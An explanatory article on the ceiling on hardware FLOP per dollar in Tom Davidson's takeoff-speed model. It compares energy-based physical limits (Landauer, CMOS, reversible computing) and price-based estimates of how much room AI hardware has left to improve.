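# The ceiling on hardware FLOP per dollar in Davidson's takeoff model

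## What the ceiling is and how Davidson's model uses it

The ceiling on hardware FLOP per dollar is an assumption in a model of AI progress that Tom Davidson, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published in June 2023. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training an AI system takes an enormous number of them. FLOP per dollar, or FLOP/$, is the number of these operations that a dollar of hardware spending buys, adjusted for inflation. It has risen for decades, but Davidson assumes that physics limits how high it can go and that progress fades as hardware nears that limit.

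This assumption is part of a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, presents a website where anyone can change the model's parameters and see how the results change.

### Where hardware enters the calculation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls this takeoff speed, so fewer years means a faster takeoff. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many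 copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people now doing the work.

He then treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at some speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten. The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

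The speed comes from an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind the summary, gives an example with a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP/$ at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%, and developers cross the gap in about 13 years. (These rates are continuous, so a quantity growing at 40% increases by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.49, each year.) If FLOP/$ stopped growing at the start and nothing else changed, the total would drop to 70% and developers would take nearly 20 years to cross the gap.

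In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer disputes that the factors simply multiply, citing a comparison of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, in which the transformer's advantage widens as training runs get bigger. The reviewer calculates that between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations, a fixed software multiplier would understate the gain by a factor of about 150. This figure rests on one change of architecture, so it is hard to know how far it generalises. But if the reviewer is right, a ceiling on hardware limits progress more than the identity implies, because it would also limit the gains from better algorithms.

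### From research spending to cheaper computation

Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra on which Davidson builds, extended the past trend in FLOP/$ until it reached a maximum. Davidson makes the trend depend on research instead. He uses a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists apply to technologies where new ideas become harder to find. Its core is a single rule: each time cumulative research spending doubles, FLOP/$ doubles r times. In terms of growth rates,

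g(FLOP/$) = r × g(cumulative research spending)

which is the same as making FLOP/$ proportional to cumulative spending raised to the power r. With r = 5, doubling everything that firms and governments have ever spent on hardware research would multiply FLOP/$ by 32.

To estimate r, Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, adjusted for inflation. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these results:

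| Period | Growth of FLOP/$ | Growth of cumulative spending | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson's median for the current value of r is 5.2, the figure for GPUs (the graphics processors on which most AI training runs). He chooses it because returns have been worse recently than over the long run, and they look a little better for GPUs than for hardware in general. He adds that the true value could be higher if returns go back to their long-run level, or lower if they are now worse than they were in 2008–2018.

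The data behind these numbers are limited. For every row except the GPU one, Davidson used FLOP/$ values from only three dates, 1970, 2008 and 2018. The GPU row has a different weakness, because it compares the progress of one kind of chip with research spending by the whole semiconductor industry. These problems don't make 5.2 a bad central guess, but the data are too weak to justify precision to one decimal place.

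The fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 might be a sign of an approaching limit. FLOP/$ grew more slowly after 2008 partly because cumulative spending was growing more slowly. However, if r had stayed at 7.1, spending growth of 5.4% would still have produced FLOP/$ growth of about 38%, and the observed rate was 23%. So on these figures returns did worsen, but a single drop between two periods isn't enough to show where a limit lies, or even whether a limit caused the drop.

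Research has diminishing returns even when r is constant. Each doubling of FLOP/$ takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. At r = 5.2 that factor is about 1.14, an increase that an industry with a growing budget can easily afford.

Davidson expects budgets to grow much faster once governments and firms "wake up" to the value of advanced AI. He guesses that annual spending on hardware research would then rise at 17% a year. If cumulative spending rose at that rate too, FLOP/$ would grow at 88% and double roughly every nine months. Cumulative spending would take years to reach that rate, because it has been building up for half a century and a surge in annual spending adds to it only slowly. At first, FLOP/$ would keep doubling about every three years. Annual spending also has a cap, separate from the ceiling on FLOP/$. The summary sets this cap at 1% of world GDP, while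 the *Takeoff speeds report* sets it at 3%, or about $2.5 trillion a year.

AI then starts to contribute to hardware research. As it automates more of the cognitive work in chip design, better hardware makes it possible to train and run more capable AI, which improves hardware further. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a condition for this loop to accelerate in a simplified version of the model. Physical capital, such as laboratory equipment, accounts for a share α of hardware research, and AI cannot replace it. Once AI does all the cognitive work, each doubling of FLOP/$ arrives sooner than the last if r × (1 − α) is greater than 1. Davidson's values are α = 0.3 and r of about 5, so the product is about 3.5 and the condition holds. Taken literally, the equation then implies that FLOP/$ becomes infinite in finite time. Delays in manufacturing new chips would slow the process at first but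 not stop it.

### What the ceiling does

In the model, the growth of FLOP/$ is limited by a decline in r. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that r "decreases towards 0 as FLOP/$ approaches physical limits". Hardware progress therefore slows gradually, as each doubling takes a larger multiple of the research needed for the previous one. When r has fallen to 1, a doubling of FLOP/$ takes twice as much research as the previous one. At 0.5 it takes four times as much, and at 0.1 about a thousand times as much.

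With α at 0.3, the loop stops being self-accelerating when r drops below about 1.4. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last unless spending on chips grows fast enough to compensate. At that point r is still well above zero, so FLOP/$ is still below its maximum.

An example shows how early the effect can begin. Suppose that hardware has six orders of magnitude left to gain, and that r falls in a straight line from 5.2 to zero as hardware uses them up. The six orders of magnitude and the straight line are assumptions made for this example, not Davidson's. A tenfold increase in cumulative research then yields about 3.5 orders of magnitude, where a constant r would have yielded 5.2. The next tenfold increase yields only about 1.5 more. If r instead stayed at 5.2 until hardware reached the ceiling, hardware would get there before cumulative research had grown fifteenfold. The two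 rules give quite different forecasts for the same ceiling, so a reader needs to know how r changes as hardware approaches the ceiling as well as where the ceiling is.

It is hard to establish exactly what the ceiling is and how the model uses it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, that combine capital, labour and effective compute. The rest of the model turns the output of research into more efficient hardware and software, and this step uses the parameter r, and with it the ceiling. Epoch AI's code, the *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its parameters from a separate spreadsheet. Users can run it with aggressive, best-guess or conservative values, which the program treats as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles respectively when it samples at random.

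Two passages of the *Takeoff speeds report* explain why r declines, one on the returns to hardware research and the other on physical limits. Neither gives a number for the limit or an equation for the decline, and neither cites a physical estimate, such as one based on the Landauer limit (the minimum energy dissipated in erasing a bit of information). The value the simulation uses is therefore unconfirmed, as are its unit, its range and the reasons for choosing it. It would be wrong to present a figure from Bio Anchors or later work as Davidson's.

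The later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same device in its model of software progress. In that model, returns to software research become less favourable as algorithms approach the limits of their efficiency, and progress slows.

### FLOP per dollar as FLOP per chip

The "dollar" in FLOP/$ is slightly misleading. Davidson thinks that after the "wake up" the world's supply of computation will be limited by how fast firms can design and manufacture chips, not by buyers' willingness to pay. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore interprets "dollars spent on FLOP" as something like the number of chips in the world, and FLOP/$ as FLOP per chip. All growth in FLOP/$ then comes from hardware research, and all growth in spending comes from making more chips. Davidson knowingly ignores that a surge in demand would probably raise the price of a chip of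 given quality.

The ceiling limits what a chip of a given cost can do. If a shortage doubled the market price of AI chips, buyers would get half as much computation per dollar, but FLOP/$ in the model and its distance from the ceiling would not change. Ignoring such price changes is reasonable for a long-run limit, but it means that nobody can test the ceiling directly against prices from a boom.

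FLOP/$ also depends on how long a chip lasts, because total operations are the chip's speed in operations per second multiplied by its working life. The historical FLOP/$ series that Davidson took from Bio Anchors assumes a life of two years. A longer life would raise FLOP/$ without any improvement in the chip.

Physical law can limit how many operations a chip performs per joule, but it does not determine what the chip costs to build. A ceiling in FLOP/$ therefore also requires an economic assumption about manufacturing cost.

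### Davidson's answer on physical limits

The obvious objection to extrapolating past progress is that chips are already near the limits of present technology, so the trend will overshoot. Davidson says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that investigating how long progress could continue within the current hardware paradigm, or how promising the alternatives are, was beyond his scope. He takes an "outside view", extrapolating the observed relation between research and results without examining the engineering. He considers whether a closer look would show that he overestimates future progress and answers, "Plausibly, but it's not obvious to me."

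Davidson doubts it for three reasons. The growth model already makes each doubling of FLOP/$ harder to achieve than the last. The decline of r adds to this difficulty, and he describes it as an additional conservative adjustment to simple extrapolation. Progress might also be faster in a new paradigm than in the present one.

The point about rising difficulty is sound, but an r fitted to past decades reflects how quickly research became harder while the existing methods still worked. It would be of little use for predicting whether those methods will abruptly stop working.

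How conservative the decline of r is depends on where the ceiling lies. A ceiling a few orders of magnitude above today's hardware would lower r within the years that matter for takeoff. But if the ceiling is fifteen orders of magnitude away, r might stay close to 5.2 for the whole period, and the adjustment would then barely be conservative. Davidson's reply cannot settle this without an estimate of the limit, which he left out of scope.

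It is also unclear whether the model's "physical limits" are those of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, or those of any possible computer, which may be far higher. The objection concerns CMOS. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated a limit for CMOS, but it was published in December 2023, six months after Davidson's work.

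A new paradigm might bring faster progress, but it might also arrive late. If CMOS stalled ten years before a successor was ready, FLOP/$ would flatten and then climb again, and an r that only ever declines smoothly cannot reproduce that path. Davidson nearly concedes this when he discusses which research budget to count. He notes that work on specialising existing chips for AI matters most over short periods, but that over longer periods entirely new computing paradigms must be invented, so the relevant budget is much larger and includes fields such as materials science. He concludes that the model might underestimate hardware progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term.

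## Estimates from the energy cost of computing

Davidson gives no physical estimate to support the ceiling, so one has to come from elsewhere. Estimates often start from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which also limits the number of operations per joule (FLOP/J). Converting FLOP/J to FLOP/$ requires prices, but the energy limit alone shows how much room hardware might have to improve.

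### The least energy needed to erase a bit

A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it means putting it into one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. The number of possible states falls from two to one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T they do so by absorbing heat of at least

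kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules and ln 2 is 0.69, so each erasure takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

In 2012, physicists measured the heat from erasing a single bit for the first time. They tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells created by a laser (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*). Later experiments reached the Landauer limit, but only with very slow erasure (*Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport*, 2022). Faster erasure uses more energy, and calculations in *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) confirm that the minimum extra energy is inversely proportional to the time taken.

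How slowly a bit must be erased to get near the limit depends on the device. For an idealised memory made of a single quantum state, *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) suggests that the shortest erasure time is about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. That is roughly 25 femtoseconds at room temperature, and a present-day transistor takes about 4,000 times as long to switch. So speed alone does not seem to rule out erasing bits near the limit at present clock rates, although this result for a single device does not show that a whole processor could do so.

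### From erasures to FLOP

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, converts the Landauer limit into FLOP/J in a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It assumes that each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so about 8 bits are lost. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 bit erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. It estimates that the chips of March 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement.

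The answer shifts by one order of magnitude for every tenfold change in the number of erasures:

| Erasures per FLOP | Limit (FLOP/J) | Room above 10^13 FLOP/J (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^18 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^17 | 4.5 |

Ten erased bits per operation is a low count because it covers only the information lost between the inputs and the output. Ordinary logic also loses information at intermediate steps. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and returns one, and a multiplier contains many such gates. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very lean 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. The number of gates grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier would switch about 120. If each switch erases a bit, the second row of the table applies. A circuit could get down to 10 only by leaving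 nearly all of its intermediate results unerased, which would already make it a partly reversible computer.

### The limit for present chips

Ho and colleagues base their estimate on today's kind of chip, which is digital, represents information as electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic, and loses nearly all the stored energy as heat whenever it switches. They assume 4-bit numbers because lower precision takes less energy, which makes the bound more optimistic. They count the energy used by transistors and wires and the energy lost to leakage, but ignore the energy for storing information and for brief short circuits during switching, since both are small.

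For transistors, the calculation is

energy per FLOP = energy per switch × switches per FLOP

A transistor must hold its state against thermal noise, which probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. With earlier analyses also in view, Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. (They give the Landauer energy as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip hardly matters beside so wide a range.)

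To count switches, they add up the gates in a known design for a 4-bit multiplier and get 368 transistors. They reduce this to 300, because designing a circuit as a whole usually saves some transistors, and assume that a tenth of the 300 switch in each operation, which gives the minimum of 30 switches. But real chips have large overheads. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve such operations, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper end of the range is therefore 3,000 switches. Transistors alone would then limit chips to between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J.

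Wires cost energy because a chip has to charge or discharge them to send a signal:

energy per FLOP = capacitance per metre × average wire length × wires per FLOP × voltage²

| Quantity | Present chips | Range at the limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-10 farads | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 | No real improvement from 2007 to 2022; a tenfold gain would be optimistic |
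| Average wire length | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm | About five times the spacing between transistor gates |
| Wires charged per FLOP | not estimated separately | 30 to 3,000 | At least one for each transistor that switches |
| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | At much lower voltages, "on" and "off" become hard to tell apart |

Ho and colleagues report a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J for wires, but they mistakenly multiply by the voltage instead of its square. Using the square gives a range of 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, with a midpoint about four times higher. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the final estimate, and the error may not affect that estimate at all if the simulation behind it uses the right formula.

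Leakage is the current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, it would consume 520 watts at the rates of older transistor designs. A newer design, the FinFET, cuts this to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their model.

Ho and colleagues then draw values at random from all the ranges, allowing for unknown correlations between them. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits. To compare the two, they assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. They also give a range of 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. This range covers only about one standard deviation on either side, so under their model there is roughly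 a one in three chance that the true limit lies outside it. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of switches per FLOP, which spans a factor of 100 and enters the calculations for both transistors and wires.

### Why the two limits are so far apart

Forethought's limit is about 6,400 times the CMOS limit, a gap of 3.8 orders of magnitude. But Forethought's limit is for 8-bit operations and the CMOS limit is for 4-bit ones, and the gap is wider when both use the same precision. At 8 bits, the CMOS limit falls to 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J and the gap grows to 4.4 orders of magnitude. At 4 bits, Forethought's method would give about 5 erasures per FLOP and a limit of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/J, for a gap of 4.1 orders of magnitude.

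At the midpoints of the CMOS ranges, a 4-bit FLOP takes 300 switches, compared with 5 erasures in Forethought's method, which explains a factor of 60 in this gap. Each switch takes 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, about 60 times the Landauer energy. Wires and the effect of averaging over such wide ranges together account for roughly another factor of four. None of these factors follows from Landauer's principle alone, and people disagree about whether a physical limit should include them.

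### Are the extra costs physics or design?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the GPUs of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. His first reason is reliability. He says the Landauer energy, kT ln 2, is enough to erase a bit only if the erasure takes forever or fails half the time. In his model, the chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy per bit rises, and reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), or about 55 times the Landauer energy.

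His second reason is the energy that wires use. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile has to dissipate the energy of a bit to pass the signal on. This model predicts about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, close to what real wires use.

DaemonicSigil replies in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell confuses the energy that holds a bit in place with the energy lost in erasing it. A high barrier between two states makes a bit reliable, but a machine can recover much of the energy it puts into the barrier. In *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil simulates one way to do this. The machine lowers the barrier, then raises the energy of the unwanted state slowly enough for the particle to leave before much energy goes into lifting it. The chance of erasing the bit successfully approaches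 1. Cannell objects that moving the barrier reliably is itself a bit operation that requires the same energy. But the barrier moves the same way whatever the bit held, so its movement carries no information that the machine would have to erase.

In the same discussion, Mike Frank, a researcher on reversible computing whose work both sides cite, says that his figure of about 1 electronvolt applies to conventional designs, which throw away the signal energy. Better erasure methods can get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take more time, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. So DaemonicSigil seems right about the physics, while Cannell's figure remains reasonable for the chips that people know how to build.

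Cannell's argument about wires is weaker. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes points out that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. He calculates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be well above the noise in a wire. Chips use about 500 millivolts because ordinary transistors need that much to switch. The energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than they would at 0.7 millivolts. Engineers could avoid this waste with tiny voltage converters at each transistor, or with switches that work at about a millivolt, such as nanoscale mechanical relays. Byrnes thinks some of these approaches are sound in principle but says he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for them.

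There is also a direct counterexample to the tile model. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the outcome of a contest to check Cannell's claims, includes a calculation that a 100-metre coaxial cable would lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The bottom of Cannell's range is 10. The organiser, a layman who was initially sympathetic to Cannell, concludes that the tile model is probably invalid. Cannell replies that such cables are far too big for a chip, that he regrets calling his limit "fundamental", and that he meant a trade-off between energy and space.

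Cannell's tile model matches real wires, but so does the ordinary formula, which gives about 100 femtojoules per millimetre at present capacitance and 0.7 volts. The match therefore does not favour the tile model over the formula. At 0.1 volts, the tile model predicts about 10 femtojoules per millimetre and the ordinary formula gives 2, so the tile model would understate how much energy lower voltages could save.

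The dispute matters less for conventional chips, because Cannell's 1 electronvolt per switch is almost exactly the midpoint of the range that Ho and colleagues use, so their limit already includes his reliability cost. Part of the remaining difference arises because Cannell assumes that about half of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, while Ho and colleagues assume about a tenth. For an H100 at 700 watts, the first assumption implies about 10^-17 joules per switch and the second about 5 × 10^-17, so this choice alone changes the apparent room for improvement fivefold.

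### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat output only for operations that lose information. An operation loses no information if its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0, but a gate that also outputs its inputs does not.

Intermediate results accumulate in a reversible computer, and erasing them would use the energy that the design is meant to save. The computer can instead copy out the answer and run the calculation backwards to clear its memory. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the chip needs extra space to hold the intermediate results in the meantime.

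The circuits also have to avoid losing energy as they switch. A conventional chip connects a wire straight to a fixed voltage, which wastes half of CV² as heat (C is the capacitance of the wire and V the voltage). Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually over a time t and lose only about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss per operation to a tenth, but it then takes ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. This is a poor trade where chips cost more than electricity. Leakage also adds up over the longer operation, so there is a limit to how much slowing down helps.

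In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank describes a "sweet spot" where the energy saved by reversible computing outweighs the overhead, and expects it to shift as reversible devices improve. He estimates that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. The lack of progress is therefore weak evidence that reversible computing cannot work, though it is stronger evidence that a competitive product is not close. By 2026 Vaire Computing was developing chips that recycle energy, but a reversible processor that could replace GPUs for AI would be a much larger achievement.

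Very cold devices are another way to approach the Landauer limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at −269 °C, where the minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, which cancels the benefit of the lower minimum. Real refrigerators need more, and Amir notes that cooling removes much of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. A processor is also much more complex than a memory bit.

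### How much room is left

Forethought's figure of 10^13 FLOP/J for the chips of March 2025 gives a more recent starting point than the H100. The room above it depends on the precision to which it refers:

| Precision of the 10^13 figure | CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Room to the CMOS limit | Room to the Landauer-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10^15 | 470 times (2.7 orders of magnitude) | 6.8 orders of magnitude |
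| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120 times (2.1) | 6.5 |
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10^14 | 29 times (1.5) | 6.2 |

The last column uses Forethought's method, with 5, 10 and 20 erasures per FLOP. The CMOS column depends heavily on the assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, but real chips may gain less from low precision. If halving the precision only doubled the H100's output at the same power, it would perform 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 8 bits, leaving room for about a 400-fold improvement instead of a 200-fold one.

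Chips have also improved since March 2025. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit precision. Extrapolating that trend to December 2026 gives about a 1.6-fold improvement, which would take 0.2 orders of magnitude off every entry in the table.

Transistors themselves are still improving, though perhaps more slowly. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) describes a new IBM chip technology that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip IBM presented in 2021. Doubling every 2.7 years would have multiplied efficiency by about 3.6 over the same five years. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPUs also gain from better chip design, and IBM's technology may take another five years to reach the market.

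At the GPU pace, CMOS would reach the central estimate of its limit 13 to 24 years after March 2025, depending on which row of the table is right. A surge in hardware research like the one Davidson models would bring that date forward.

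## Estimates from chip scaling and from prices

Converting a limit on FLOP/J into one on FLOP/$ requires prices for electricity and hardware. Most of the money goes on chips and the data centres around them, and much less on electricity.

### From joules to dollars

The cost of an operation has two parts:

cost per FLOP = (hardware cost ÷ FLOP performed over the hardware's life) + (electricity price ÷ FLOP/J)

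Davidson uses the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, as an example in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*. It rents for $1 an hour and performs about 10^14 FLOP per second, which comes to 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/$. The chip draws 0.4 kilowatts, so at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 4 cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) similarly found that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of training leading models, although their totals also include staff.

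Even if hardware were free, the price of electricity would limit FLOP/$. A dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. At the CMOS limit of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers, the cap would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP/$. At Forethought's Landauer-based limit, which is for 8-bit numbers, it would be about 10^27. The A100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, for which the CMOS limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J and the cap would be about 10^22 FLOP/$, about 29,000 times the A100 figure. All of these caps would double if the price of electricity halved.

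Electricity makes up a larger share of the total in the same calculation for a chip in use in 2026. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, puts the full cost of Nvidia's GB200 at about $55,000 per chip, including its share of the servers, network and building, for a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits. Spread over three years, that is $2.09 an hour. If the chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts (an assumption for this example), electricity adds $0.20 an hour, or 9% of the total. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the A100's peak as 312 trillion FLOP per second, and Davidson's figure for that chip is about a third of this. At the same fraction of its peak, the GB200 delivers about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/$, or 3.5 times as much as the A100. The 16-bit CMOS cap is about 8,000 times higher than the GB200's figure (3.9 orders of magnitude).

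It helps to split FLOP/$ into two factors:

FLOP/$ = FLOP/J × joules used per dollar of total cost

The GB200 uses about 3.1 million joules per dollar spent on hardware and electricity combined. If hardware were free, it would use 36 million joules per dollar. FLOP/$ could therefore rise by up to 11 times more than FLOP/J does (25 times for the A100), but only if manufacturers make chips much cheaper per watt. If a chip's cost and power stayed the same, FLOP/$ would improve at the same rate as FLOP/J.

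FLOP per dollar could also improve more slowly than FLOP/J. Veedrac (2021), in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, notes that one way to save energy is to spend more on hardware and run it at a lower clock speed. This raises FLOP/J but also hardware cost, so it is usually not worth it while electricity is less than a tenth of the total cost.

It is hard to say whether manufacturing will get cheaper. In the discussion below *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a reader who works in the chip industry points out that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. One such factory cost $17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Another reader replies that factories have also become more productive, so the cost per chip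 has stayed fairly steady. Even so, firms must still find the money for each new factory.

Stacking transistors in layers may not help much either. The first reader argues that each layer needs its own manufacturing steps, so cost rises with the number of layers, and each added step raises the chance of ruining the chip.

Lower profit margins on chips could raise FLOP/$ more quickly. Nesov estimates that eliminating avoidable margins could cut the full cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would multiply FLOP/$ by 2.5. But this could happen only once, and it would not count as hardware progress if FLOP/$ stands for FLOP per chip, as Davidson intends.

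### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* approaches the limit through the size of transistors instead of their energy use. Its data are 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Of the features that plausibly cause a GPU to be faster, two turned out to explain nearly all of the variation: the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) and the process size, a manufacturer's label in nanometres that roughly tracks the size of a transistor. The fitted equation is

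log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size)

Transistor count enters the equation only indirectly, through the number of cores. Cutting the process size from 7 to 0.7 nanometres with the same number of cores would multiply performance by only 2.5. Most of the benefit of smaller transistors comes from fitting more cores on a chip. Because core count and process size have changed together for years, the equation can't cleanly separate their effects, and Epoch AI warns against interpreting the coefficients as causal.

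The model then extends both trends until they hit limits. Transistors stop shrinking at a randomly drawn size, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. A prototype transistor from 2020 was 0.7 nanometres wide at its thinnest part, only a little wider than a silicon atom. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. The fewest in any GPU in the data is about 600,000 per core, and GPUs used for machine learning have had at least 2.4 million, so the model draws a second limit from around that range. Performance stays flat once a chip reaches this second limit.

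In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and all progress ends in 2033. Performance peaks at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP per second, sometime between 2027 and 2035. These figures are for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and exclude tensor cores, the specialised units that perform most of the computation in AI training.

The RTX 5090, a gaming GPU released in 2025, is already in the predicted range. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 105 trillion 32-bit FLOP per second outside its tensor cores, compared with about 67 trillion for the H100. This is slightly above the bottom of the range, two years before the earliest predicted plateau, so it does not refute the forecast. The forecast will be wrong if the trend continues past 10^15 FLOP per second.

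AI hardware has improved mostly in ways that Epoch AI's model leaves out. The H100's tensor cores perform 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, about 15 times its ordinary 32-bit rate, and halving the precision explains at most a small part of that difference. The GB200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, is 2.5 times faster again. The model also leaves out stacked chips and new kinds of hardware, does not treat heat separately, and assumes that AI programs can use far more cores. In effect, it predicts when one established way of making GPUs faster will reach its limit.

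When Epoch AI fits the model to typical GPUs instead of the best ones, the predicted peak rises to between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15, although the physical limits are the same. This is a reason for caution, because it shows that the peak depends on which past trend one extends as well as on the size of atoms.

Epoch AI converts its peak into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP/$, assuming constant GPU prices and three years of use. This seems to be a mistake, because three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so those numbers are the total output of one GPU before dividing by its price. For a $10,000 GPU, the result would be about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/$, four orders of magnitude lower. Anyone who took the published figure as a ceiling would wrongly conclude that ordinary GPUs can still improve by several orders of magnitude in FLOP/$.

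### The cap in Bio Anchors

Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) sets an explicit maximum of 10^24, stated directly in FLOP/$. Epoch AI describes FLOP/$ as levelling off after rising about six orders of magnitude from 2020, and *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the same number. Both figures are rounded. Cotra's model starts in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/$, which is 6.4 orders of magnitude below the maximum. FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years in the model, which implies a 2020 value of about 10^17, seven orders of magnitude below the maximum.

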